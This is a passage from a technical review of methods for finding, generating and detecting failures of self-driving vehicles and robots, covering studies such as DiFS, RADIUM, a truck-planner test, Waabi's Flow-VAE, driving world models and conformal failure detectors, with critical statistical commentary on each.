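| Lander, AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| F-16, DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16, AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

AST's lander results show mode collapse. Nine in ten of its samples failed, but they resembled only 3 percent of the genuine failures. DiFS's samples failed less often but included both main types of failure, in which constant errors in the lander's observed position and tilt make it drift one way or the other.

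The coverage scores matter because DiFS is not guaranteed to generate each type of failure in the right proportion. After the first round, its training data come mostly from the diffusion model itself, and the published algorithm does not reweight them to match the disturbance model. The proportions could be checked only because the simulators were fast enough for millions or billions of plain runs, which would be impractical for an engineer with a slow simulator. Delecki and colleagues also don't use the samples to estimate the probability of failure.

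### Finding failures and repairing the policy

The methods above leave the repair to the engineer. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) combines the search for failures with automatic changes to the policy, the program that chooses the machine's actions. Two of the three researchers later worked on CalNF.

Their search uses gradients, which show how a small change in the environment would change the outcome. A plain success or failure has no useful gradient, so they give each run a cost, *J*, and count it as a failure if the cost reaches a threshold, J*. They then sample environments, φ, in proportion to

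p(φ) × e^(−[J* − J(φ)]₊)

where the bracket is roughly the shortfall from the threshold, or zero for a failure. An environment that almost causes a failure therefore keeps much of its probability, and the gradient points towards worse ones. Each step moves in that direction, adds some random noise and then accepts or rejects the move by a rule that keeps the samples faithful to the formula. The noise helps the search escape from a single type of failure.

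RADIUM alternates between searching for failures and sampling new policies that handle those failures while staying close to the original policy. It has to search again after each repair because the repaired policy fails in different ways.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan tested RADIUM in 12 simulated environments, including drone formations, power grids, robot grasping and cars that drive by camera. The largest had 1,280 uncertain quantities. They compared RADIUM with training on random cases, training on the worst cases found by following gradients, and an existing search without gradients called "learning to collide". They also tested a version of RADIUM without gradients. They measured each repaired policy's failure rate in 1,000 random environments.

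In the environments without cameras, methods that used gradients produced safer policies than those that didn't, and RADIUM did better than the baselines of both kinds. Cameras made gradients less reliable, probably because the image changes abruptly when one object passes behind another. In the environments with cameras, the method that follows gradients to the worst case did no better than the one that learns to cause collisions. Both versions of RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, and the version with gradients did better than the other only on some tasks.

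Gradients reduced the number of iterations by up to half, but each simulation took longer. A run of the camera-driven highway task took 1.72 seconds with gradients and 0.70 without, and a drone run took 1.8 seconds instead of 0.4. Halving the iterations would not save any time on those tasks, so gradients are only worth using there if they find better policies. Gradients also require a simulator in which every step is differentiable, including image rendering, and the researchers had to write their own.

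### A commercial truck planner

Most of these tests used simple control programs. Warner and colleagues, from Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, applied AST and DiFS to a commercial planner, the software that chooses the truck's path and speed. In their main scenario, a car cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The search methods could change only where the truck perceived the car to be, and a run counted as a failure if the two vehicles collided.

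They did not measure the errors of a real sensor. Their disturbance model is a normal distribution with standard deviations, in metres, of

0.02 × distance ahead + 1 and 0.00625 × distance to the side + 0.2

For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. Warner and colleagues treat this as a safety specification. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

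A standard textbook driver model collided in 40 percent of random runs with this noise, while the commercial planner never did. The table shows the three methods' results on the commercial planner.

| | Plain simulation | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Test runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
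| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Both methods found collisions that plain simulation missed. However, comparing 300 test runs with 2,000 plain simulation runs makes the methods look more efficient than they were, because it omits training. Tuning AST took another 4,500 runs, 300 for each of 15 settings. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 1 in 670, so the failures may not be extremely rare under this noise model. The 3.1 percent for DiFS is not an estimate of that rate, because DiFS is designed to generate dangerous noise. Despite its title, the paper reports no importance-weighted probability.

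AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, yet the log-probability of its noise was about 1,380 lower than that of DiFS. Differences in run length could explain some of this gap, but the reward is probably the main cause. Because the penalty for not crashing is several thousand, the agent earns more reward by using very unlikely noise that makes a crash almost certain. In the tuning runs, reducing the penalty α from 10,000 to 1,000 made the noise much more probable but lowered the failure rate from 96 to 72 percent.

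Warner and colleagues also tried to separate the planner's mistakes from collisions that no planner could have avoided. They classed a collision as unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. By this test, four of the nine DiFS collisions were unavoidable and five were planner failures. The test is doubtful because the braking needed to avoid a vehicle ahead grows without limit as the gap closes, so it will also exceed the threshold just before impact when a planner reacts too late. On average, the required braking crossed the threshold only 0.23 seconds before the collision.

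### What the truck failures had in common

An engineer can't tell what to fix from a list of several hundred noise trajectories, so Warner and colleagues summarised 300 AST failures with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the pattern over time that accounts for the most variation among the trajectories, then the pattern that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If a few patterns account for nearly all the variation, the failures are all very similar.

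The sideways errors followed a consistent pattern. Those along the road varied more, and their first three components explained only 40 percent of the variation. A clustering algorithm sorted the components into three groups, and the researchers converted each group back into a typical noise trajectory, which they call an "eigenfailure". The eigenfailures were largest just before the collision, when errors in the perceived position mattered most. All three caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried.

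The eigenfailures included an initial rightward error in the car's perceived position that came from the search method. To cause a collision, the truck had to perceive the car too far to the left, so this first push from the AST noise did not help. Warner and colleagues attribute it to the way reinforcement learning maximises reward. An engineer who took the eigenfailure as a diagnosis might waste time looking for a sensor fault that produces the rightward error. Applying PCA to the DiFS failures would be a useful check, but the test had only nine collisions, which left little to analyse.

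The paper names mode collapse as a weakness of AST and calls for training on more varied scenarios to prevent overfitting. Its test of generalisation was narrow. The trained agent caused a collision in all 200 runs with the cut-in moved five metres closer or farther away, but the manoeuvre and the two vehicles stayed the same. Although this shows that the failure doesn't depend on one exact distance, it doesn't show that the agent has found the planner's other weaknesses.

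### Errors in the disturbance model

Running more simulations reduces chance error but can't correct a wrong disturbance model. In the distance sensor example, the crash probability was 1 in 31,600. If the true standard deviation of the errors is 10 percent larger than the analyst believes, the probability is 4.4 times as high. If it is 10 percent smaller, the probability is about seven times lower. Estimating a standard deviation to within 10 percent takes about 200 measurements. With that many, the lowest and highest plausible crash probabilities would still differ by a factor of 30, however many simulations the analyst ran.

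In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) found that the shape of the distribution matters too. They took 2,916 cut-ins recorded on German highways and described each by the two vehicles' speeds, the sideways speed of the vehicle cutting in, and the distance between them. They estimated the distribution of these four numbers once with a normalizing flow and once with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and adds the curves up. They then used importance sampling to calculate how often a simulated driver would crash under each distribution.

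The kernel estimate gave a crash probability about 40 times higher. The recordings, the simulated driver and the definition of a crash were the same, so the difference came from how each method estimated the tails of the distribution, where there were few or no recordings.

Tests on held-out cut-ins didn't settle whether the flow or the kernel estimate was better. The flow described the held-out data better overall, but for the most extreme cut-ins, the kernel estimate was better when the researchers used 40 percent of the data or less, and the two were about equal with more. Kernel estimates tend to make tails too heavy, while flows may make them too light. There was no true crash rate to compare the estimates with, and the choice of model could easily matter more than any improvement in the search algorithm.

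The truck study avoids fitting a distribution to limited data by treating the noise as a specification. However, its model adds up log-probabilities as if the error at each time step were independent of the last, and real perception errors often persist. With independent noise, the chance that 50 successive readings average more than one standard deviation to the left is less than one in a trillion. If a single error drawn from the same distribution stays constant, as with a badly aligned sensor, the chance is 16 percent. A sensor could therefore meet the specification for the size of its errors and still be more dangerous than the simulated one.

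### Simulated failures on real hardware

Warner and colleagues did not examine the gap between their simulator and a real truck. Dawson, Parashar and Fan compared simulated and real driving using a one-tenth-scale car that drove by camera and had to overtake other vehicles. They tested the original policy and the repaired one in 1,000 random simulations and 20 random trials on the real car.

| Policy | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
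|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% (1 of 20) |

The researchers emphasise that the repair worked in reality as well as in simulation, with a fifth as many failures. That is plausible, but 20 trials are weak evidence, because if the repair had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would occur about 9 percent of the time.

The evidence that the simulator was too optimistic is stronger. If the original policy's true failure rate had been 4.4 percent, five or more failures in 20 trials would have had about a 1-in-700 chance. The exact 95 percent interval for the real rate is 9 to 49 percent, or two to eleven times the simulated rate. The worst failure that RADIUM predicted for the original policy did cause a crash on the real car. The simulator was therefore useful for finding a failure but poorly estimated how often failures happen, even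 for a small car on a simple task.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan add that their method can't predict a failure that the simulator doesn't model, such as a loose cable or a lost data packet. The same limit applies to the truck study, which tested only the planner and added noise to the position it received. A search over position noise could not have found the tracking fault in the Tempe crash, because the simulation would not have included the software that contained the fault.

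## Experiments that combine real and simulated events

Recordings of real emergencies show how people brake, but there are few of them. A simulator can produce any number of emergencies, though its drivers brake only as programmed. One compromise is to train a single generator on both kinds of data. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with data from Waabi, the self-driving company behind the study. The generator continues the start of a traffic scene so that something dangerous happens near the ego vehicle, the one a self-driving system would control.

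### Real and scripted emergencies

The data consist of 20-second scenes. About 10,000 are real and ordinary, and about 10,000 are simulated and critical. The researchers also searched Waabi's driving logs for real critical scenes, such as abrupt cut-ins and hard braking, and found about 500. They kept a fifth of these for testing, which left about 400 for training.

They used existing learned models to drive the ordinary traffic in the simulated scenes. They then chose or added one vehicle, gave it a standard car-following rule and programmed it to cut in or brake hard. They discarded runs that failed basic checks. One version of the script produced the most extreme manoeuvres, while another limited braking and time to collision to values roughly like those in the real scenes. Using both versions gave the best results.

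None of the recorded scenes contains a collision, so the target was near misses. A generator that often produced collisions would be inaccurate.

### From ordinary codes to critical ones

The first stage trains a variational autoencoder on ordinary and critical scenes together. Two encoders each compress a scene into a short list of numbers for every vehicle, called a code, and a decoder turns the codes back into steering and acceleration. Both encoders receive the map and the start of the scene, and one also receives what happened next.

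The second stage freezes the autoencoder and trains a flow on the critical scenes alone. For each scene, let *z*₀ be the code based on the start and *z*₁ the code that also reflects the dangerous ending. Points on the straight line between them are

z_t = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀, with *t* running from 0 to 1

A network, *v*, learns the direction and speed of travel along these lines by minimising the average of

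‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(z_t, t)‖²

Suppose a code of 0 means the car ahead keeps its speed and a code of 3 means it brakes hard. The network learns a velocity of 3, so a scene that starts at 0 ends at 3. Stopping halfway gives 1.5, which the decoder might turn into moderate braking. To generate a new scene, the model encodes only the starting scene, moves its code along the flow and decodes the result.

Gong and colleagues found that training both stages at once was unstable, because the autoencoder kept changing the codes that the flow was learning to connect. Unlike CalNF, the method doesn't infer the cause of any recorded event.

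### How much real data to use

The main score is the near-miss rate, the share of generated scenes in which the ego vehicle comes within three seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead but avoids a collision. Three seconds is twice the common threshold of 1.5 seconds, so some of these near misses are fairly mild. The researchers also measured how far the generated paths were from the recorded ones.

They varied the chance that each training example for the flow came from the real critical scenes instead of the simulated ones.

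| Share of real scenes | Near-miss rate | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.5% | 7.98 |
| 10% | 39.6% | 7.97 |
| 20% | 45.8% | 7.49 |
| 40% | 58.3% | 7.19 |
| 60% | 58.3% | 7.31 |
| 100% | 35.4% | 8.28 |

The best results came from 40 to 60 percent real data. At 40 percent, each real scene appears about 17 times as often in training as each simulated one, because there are so few real scenes.

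Most of the published near-miss rates are multiples of 1/96, so the test set probably had 96 scenes. If so, the 40 percent mixture beats simulated data alone by about 2.6 standard errors and real data alone by about 3.3. It beats the 20 percent mixture by only about 1.7 standard errors, so the best proportion is much less certain than the benefit of mixing. These estimates do not account for variation between training runs.

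The experiment varied the mix of real and simulated scenes only in the second stage. Even the flow trained on 100 percent real scenes used an autoencoder that had already learned from the simulated ones, so the results don't show how well a team with no simulated data would do.

A higher near-miss rate is also not always more realistic. If 40 percent of the real test scenes were near misses by this measure, a generator that produced 58 percent would exaggerate the danger. The published tables don't include the rate for the real scenes, although the low path error at 40 percent is some reassurance. Every test scene also began like a recording that became critical. A car might already have been drifting towards the lane line, for example, so the generator could produce fewer near misses from ordinary starts.

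### Adversarial search and control of difficulty

*Generating Useful Accident Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, 2022) describes the main competitor, STRIVE, which searches through the codes of a similar autoencoder. STRIVE adjusts the codes of a real scene until another vehicle collides with the vehicle controlled by a given planner. It then searches for a way the planner could have avoided the crash, so that engineers don't waste time on unavoidable collisions.

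| Method | Near-miss rate | Vehicles that collide | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 |
| Autoencoder, critical scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 |
| Conditional Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 |

In an online summary, Gong and colleagues call STRIVE's near-miss rate comparable to their own method's, but the two rates in the table differ by 15.6 percentage points, or about 2.3 standard errors. No mixture in the previous table matches the Flow-VAE row on both measures, so the settings for that row were probably different.

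The scoring also favours Flow-VAE, because STRIVE is designed to cause collisions and collisions count against it in this test. STRIVE looks for scenes in which a particular planner fails. In Flow-VAE, the same model moves every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, so its near misses aren't failures of any driving system. Gong and colleagues don't report how a real planner performs in them.

The published times to collision also seem inconsistent with the near-miss rate. For the autoencoder alone, the median of each scene's shortest time to collision was 2.9 seconds, so at least half of its scenes came within three seconds of a collision. Yet only 22.9 percent counted as near misses. Collisions are unlikely to explain the difference, since only 0.7 percent of vehicles collided. The two figures may cover different sets of scenes.

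Gong and colleagues also tested whether users can choose how dangerous a scene becomes. During training, the flow receives a label for each scene, based on vehicle movements and time to collision. Near misses made up 28.1 percent of the scenes generated with the label for ordinary driving, 34.3 percent with the intermediate label and 50.0 percent with the most challenging one. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is clear, at about three standard errors, but the increase from ordinary to intermediate amounts to only about six scenes. Because both the labels and the score depend on time to collision, this test can't show that scenes with the challenging label are harder for a self-driving system.

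Waabi's researchers built the generator, ran the tests and used the company's private data, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment. Other companies could run the same comparison on their own logs, but the best mixture of real and simulated events might differ if their simulators are more or less realistic than Waabi's.

### Generators that start from other data

Three other generators combine data and assumptions in different ways, but none is based on a set of real critical events as clearly documented as the one in Waabi's study.

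Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used no real data. They extended the DiFS approach so that one model can generate failures from many starting positions at a simulated intersection. The model generates sensor errors that make the ego vehicle hit another car.

Their check is the most thorough of the four. They ran up to 707 million random simulations for each direction of the other car's approach, which took three weeks on a computer cluster and produced between 1,017 and 1,892 genuine failures per direction. In the rarest case, random errors caused a collision once in 688,000 runs, while the diffusion model's errors did so 21 percent of the time and covered 80 percent of the genuine failures. The model did worse for cars from the west, where it covered only 43 percent of genuine failures, and for cars from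 the north, where its errors caused collisions only six times as often as random errors did. The researchers also set the sensor noise high enough to get a reasonable number of failures, so these rates do not apply to real cars.

In *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner trained a variational autoencoder on about 44,600 real highway cut-ins, cut-outs and cut-throughs, each to the left or right. One number in the model's latent code represents the type of manoeuvre. A penalty keeps this number near a set value for each type, so an engineer can generate a left cut-in by choosing its value.

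They call all six types safety-critical but don't report how many of the manoeuvres came close to a collision. To check the output, they measured how accurately the model reconstructed unseen manoeuvres, compared the main patterns of variation in real and generated manoeuvres, and used a separate classifier to identify each manoeuvre's type. The classifier was wrong at most 2 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the model generates a recognisable cut-in when one is requested, but a gentle cut-in would pass this check as easily as a dangerous one.

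*Synthetic Data Generation for Minimum-Exposure Navigation in a Time-Varying Environment* (Bapat, Paffenroth and Cowlagi, 2025) uses a recurrent model to generate maps of a changing danger that a vehicle would have to steer around. The researchers assume that they know the equation governing the danger but not the random disturbances. They split the model's code into two parts. One learns from a few noisy examples, and the other from those examples plus any number of noiseless ones calculated from the equation.

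The split model learned from 25, 50 or 100 noisy examples, all of them simulated. With 25, it matched the wider pool of 500 examples better overall than a model that learned only from the noisy data, without the physics equation, but its variance along one of the three main directions of variation was 3.6 times too large. With 50 examples, the model without the equation was closer on that measure. The test is also the best case for built-in physics, because the same equation generated the "real" examples, whereas an engineer's equation for a damaged drone would contain errors.

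| Generator | Real critical examples | Evidence used to check the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | About 400 for training | About 100 other real critical scenes |
| Wang and colleagues | None | 1,017 to 1,892 simulated failures per direction |
| Mammen and colleagues | Number not given | Unseen manoeuvres, a classifier and patterns of variation |
| Bapat and colleagues | None | Averages, spread and shape of 500 simulated examples |

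### Large generative driving simulators

Several companies published much larger generators in 2026, called world models, which predict what a vehicle's sensors would record next, given what the vehicle has done so far. They usually produce video, so engineers can test the perception software as well as the planner. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes one such system and gives the typical reason for building them, which is that logs can't show how a scene would have developed if the car had driven differently.

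Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to generate both camera images and laser measurements. Its demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Waymo argues that because Genie was trained on a huge range of videos, engineers can explore situations the company's cars have never encountered. For these rare events, Waymo provides clips but no measurements of their accuracy. A viewer can judge whether an elephant looks right, but probably not whether the simulated laser measurements match what a real sensor would record.

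*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a system that mixes real and simulated events directly in its training data. Its 12.6 million training clips include about 37,000 from simulation engines, 29,000 from video generators and 12,000 from public sources, such as recordings of real collisions, which together make up about 0.6 percent of the total. Staff checked the generated videos by hand, and the team reviewed the instructions used to generate them for plausible reaction times and braking distances. The results for rare events are again sequences of pictures, including a horse in a city street, a rockfall and a rear-end collision.

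NVIDIA offers more quantitative evidence for OmniDreams, which it trained on 21,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA tested four driving policies on 501 scenes, once in OmniDreams and once in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. The policies ranked in the same order in both. This is encouraging, but three of the policies were the same model with four, two or one cameras, so much of the order was easy to predict. The test also compared OmniDreams with another simulator, not with crashes on the road.

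A model can produce realistic images but respond unrealistically to the car's actions. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models, Vista and Epona, on 400 clips. Vista produced better video by two standard measures, but Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Vista and 12.5 percent for guessing. Epona's average error stayed within half a lane's width for 3.2 seconds and Vista's for 1.6, both shorter than the 5.6-second crucial part of the Tempe log. Newer models would probably do better, and two models can't establish a general rule, but engineers need to test responses separately from image quality.

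Oefinger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the training data, which mostly show careful driving. A policy that swerves in an emergency creates situations that these data rarely cover. They propose that developers state the conditions under which a simulator is valid and find a way to distinguish the simulator's errors from the policy's. The second step requires the real failure data that developers hope such simulators will replace.

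### What synthetic examples can add

Suppose an analyst has real data, *D*, and assumptions, *A*, such as a simulator's physics. A generator uses both, along with random numbers, to produce synthetic examples, *S*. For any unknown quantity θ, such as the cause of a failure or its true frequency,

p(θ | D, A, S) = p(θ | D, A)

The synthetic examples don't change the posterior, because everything in them comes from the data, the assumptions or chance. If an analyst generates 10,000 late-braking crashes from four real ones and counts them all as observations, the standard error of the average delay will appear to shrink by a factor of 50, even though the analyst still has only four real crashes.

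This is consistent with Waabi's result. Engineers know that cars cut in on many kinds of road, but a neural network can't use that knowledge unless someone puts it into a form the network can train on. Simulated scenes provide that form by combining known manoeuvres with many road layouts and traffic patterns, which fills gaps between the 400 real scenes. They help to the extent that their assumptions are right. A world model trained on public video can also add real observations from outside the company's fleet.

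The true frequency of each event has to be measured on the road. If 60 percent of the real critical scenes and 50 percent of the scripted ones were cut-ins, a mixture with 40 percent real data would contain 54 percent cut-ins. That figure depends on the engineers' choices, including how they searched the logs. Importance sampling could correct for those choices only if the engineers already knew how often each event happens.

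Engineers can still discover unexpected faults by running actual software in synthetic scenes, because the software's response is a new observation. Neither Flow-VAE nor the search in the truck study could have found the tracking fault in Tempe. A video simulator connected to Uber's software might have found it if an engineer had thought to simulate a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and if the generated sensor data had confused the classifier in the same way.

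## Detection experiments with few or no recorded failures

Engineers can model successful runs instead of simulating failures, and raise an alarm when a new run departs from that model. The detector built on CalNF instead scored how well new data matched one known failure.

Most recent experiments use robots that learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, and the robot's policy, a neural network, learns to choose movements from camera images and the robot's position. Nearly all the demonstrations are successes. The failures come later and vary a lot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows one policy trying to put a square nut on a peg. In different runs, it dropped the nut early, dropped it late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up.

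### What the detectors measure

Each detector gives every moment of a run a score, which should rise as the run becomes less like a success.

One kind of score measures the novelty of what the robot observes. In random network distillation, a network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The second network's error is usually larger on unfamiliar observations because it was not trained on them. Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, uses a flow to map observations to random noise. Familiar observations map to points near the centre of a bell curve, and the score is the squared distance from that centre. However, a novel situation may be harmless. For example, a robot that learned to wipe a table with a white towel might do well with a green one.

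Another kind of score measures disagreement among planned actions. Many policies are generative models, so they can produce several plans for the same image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, sort the planned positions into the cells of a grid and calculate their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few cells. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large but the entropy is only 1 bit. Plans scattered evenly over 16 cells, a better sign of confusion, have an entropy of 4 bits. An earlier method, STAC, compares each plan with the previous one over the period both cover. None of these scores can detect a policy that is confidently wrong.

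A learned world model provides a third kind of score by predicting what the cameras should show next. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained one on 83 successful runs of a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables under a technician's remote control. They used either the model's prediction error or its uncertainty as the score. With thresholds set from seven successful runs, uncertainty detected 95 percent of failures on average and prediction error 88 percent. Both correctly left about 88 percent of successful runs unflagged. The test had only nine failures, so each one accounts for 11 percentage points of the detection rate.

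### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration turns a score into an alarm without using any failures. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, apply it to a surgical robot as follows:

1. Collect *N* successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Find the highest score in each run and sort these *N* maxima from lowest to highest.
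3. Choose a target false-alarm rate, α.
4. Set the threshold at the maximum in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The experiments used 19 successful runs per task and a 5 percent target. Since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 19 maxima, which is the largest.

If a twentieth successful run is made under the same conditions, then before anyone looks at the scores, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest one. The new run therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19 and causing a false alarm. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

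A 5 percent target requires at least 19 runs, and a 1 percent target requires at least 99. Ten runs can guarantee no better than 1/11, or 9.1 percent.

The 5 percent is an average over all the sets of 19 runs a team might collect. If all 19 runs have low scores, the threshold will be too low. The chance that a team gets a true false-alarm rate above 10 percent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5 percent. The 5 percent target also applies separately to each run and each detector. A robot that completes 200 successful runs a day could raise ten false alarms daily, and two cameras with separate 5 percent thresholds could together raise twenty.

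The guarantee fails when conditions change. Ward and colleagues list different surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as possible causes. Some studies also use a less exact calculation. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), for example, omits the correction that changes *N* to *N* + 1 and calls its false-alarm level approximate.

Even if conditions stay the same, the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures. If an engineer replaced the score with one random number per run, the false-alarm rate would still be 5 percent, but the detector would catch only about 5 percent of failures.

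A guarantee about missed failures requires recorded failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate a warning system on unsafe examples and need about 1/ε of them to keep the miss rate below ε. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), *N* unsafe examples can guarantee a miss rate no lower than 1/(N + 1). The 25 unsafe flights in its quadcopter test therefore allow a guaranteed miss rate of 3.8 percent. With one recorded failure, a team could guarantee only a miss rate of at most 50 percent, which is weaker than the zero miss rate of an alarm that sounds constantly.

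### Detecting failures without failure data

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones. The simulated robots placed a nut on a peg, moved a can, assembled a hanging tool frame and passed a hammer between two arms. A real two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. The researchers also changed the conditions, for instance by raising a simulated camera 10 cm during a run or giving the real robot a green towel when it had trained with white and grey ones.

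The simulation experiments used 97 to 989 successful runs per task for calibration and 125 to 2,000 runs per condition for testing. The real-world tests had 20 or 50 runs each. The two baselines were STAC and a method that measures the distance from each observation to the nearest cluster of familiar observations.

The best detection score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. These figures are somewhat flattering because they use the best score for each setting, while a user would have to choose one before seeing the results. The most consistent choice was logpZO, which took 0.04 seconds per step on one task, compared with 1.45 for STAC. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC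 raised its alarms after a successful run would have finished.

When conditions changed on the real robot, thresholds calibrated on ordinary runs sometimes flagged almost every success as a failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs. Five of the eight real-robot calibrations used only 12 to 18 runs to set the width of the threshold band, fewer than the 19 that a 5 percent guarantee requires.

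Römer and colleagues designed their method, FIPER, to ignore harmless novelty by raising an alarm only when both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are scattered. They tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one, then tested it on 1,540 runs, 40 of them on the real tasks.

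FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 78 percent over the five tasks, but the result depends on the type of threshold. Of the four baselines, logpZO scored 69 percent, STAC 68 percent, random network distillation on actions 62 percent, and distance to familiar clusters 61 percent.

| FIPER's threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | No |
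| Conformal band over time | 72% | 16% | If conditions stay the same |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | If conditions stay the same |

The 78 percent in the main comparison comes from the simple time-varying threshold, which flagged more than a third of successful runs. Even the two conformal thresholds flagged successful runs more often than their targets of 1 to 10 percent. One likely reason is that the researchers deliberately changed the conditions in 1,090 of the 1,540 test runs. On the real robots, ten calibration runs were too few to support any target below 9.1 percent.

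### The surgical robot study

Huang and colleagues used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot. They studied two tasks in simulation (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two on the real robot with synthetic tissue (pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt). They trained a world model on 100 to 250 demonstrations per task, then tested it on 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones. The failures covered 20 types, such as dropped needles, blood on the lens and a frozen camera image.

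The model takes in recent images and the commands sent to the robot, and learns which images should follow a few steps later. Like logpZO, it converts the actual image back into noise and uses its squared distance from the centre as the score. The table shows results for the robot's wrist camera, except for the two scores based on planned actions, which don't depend on a single view.

| Score | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
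|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' world-model score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same score without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of planned actions | 29.4% | 0% |
| World-model prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| General vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |
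| World-model uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |

The 2.5 percent false alarm rate comes from two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9 percent. When trained four times with different random seeds, the method caught 93.4 percent of failures on average, with an average false alarm rate of 4.7 percent.

Both scores based on planned actions missed all 40 runs in which the needle or ring slipped in the gripper, presumably because the policy continued as it would have without a slip. Camera position mattered as much as the choice of score. With a fixed camera farther away, the best method detected only 46 percent of failures.

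World-model uncertainty did best in Ward and colleagues' study but worst in the study by Huang and colleagues, although they had to adapt it to a different model. A score that works on one robot may not work on another.

The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open. Their method detected 98.7 percent of these, but only 87.8 percent of the 90 that occurred naturally. The lower figure is probably closer to the detection rate in ordinary use.

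### Earning credit for waiting

A robot usually stops when it completes a task, but a failing robot keeps trying until it reaches a time limit. Failed runs therefore last longer, and a detector that responds only to elapsed time can appear to predict them. Römer and colleagues had noticed this problem in STAC, which adds up its scores over a run. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it affects published results, including FIPER's.

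They replaced the detector's score with a step counter that uses no sensor data, then calibrated and tested it the same way. The table shows balanced accuracy on FIPER's five tasks. The last column includes only runs that were still going after a quarter of the maximum time. At that point the count is the same for every run, so it can do no better than 50 percent.

| Task | FIPER | Clock | FIPER at a quarter of the time |
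|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing the T | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing the chair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks. In the T-pushing task, every failed test run lasted until the 38-step limit, so a late alarm caught all the failures and went off in few successful runs.

Li and colleagues also derive the best score that any clock could achieve:

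balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

Here *D* is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful runs that have ended and the share of failed runs that have. If 95 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures have ended by step 30, *D* is 0.9 and a clock can reach 95 percent. An engineer can calculate this limit from the run lengths alone. The limit was at least 76 percent in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues examined.

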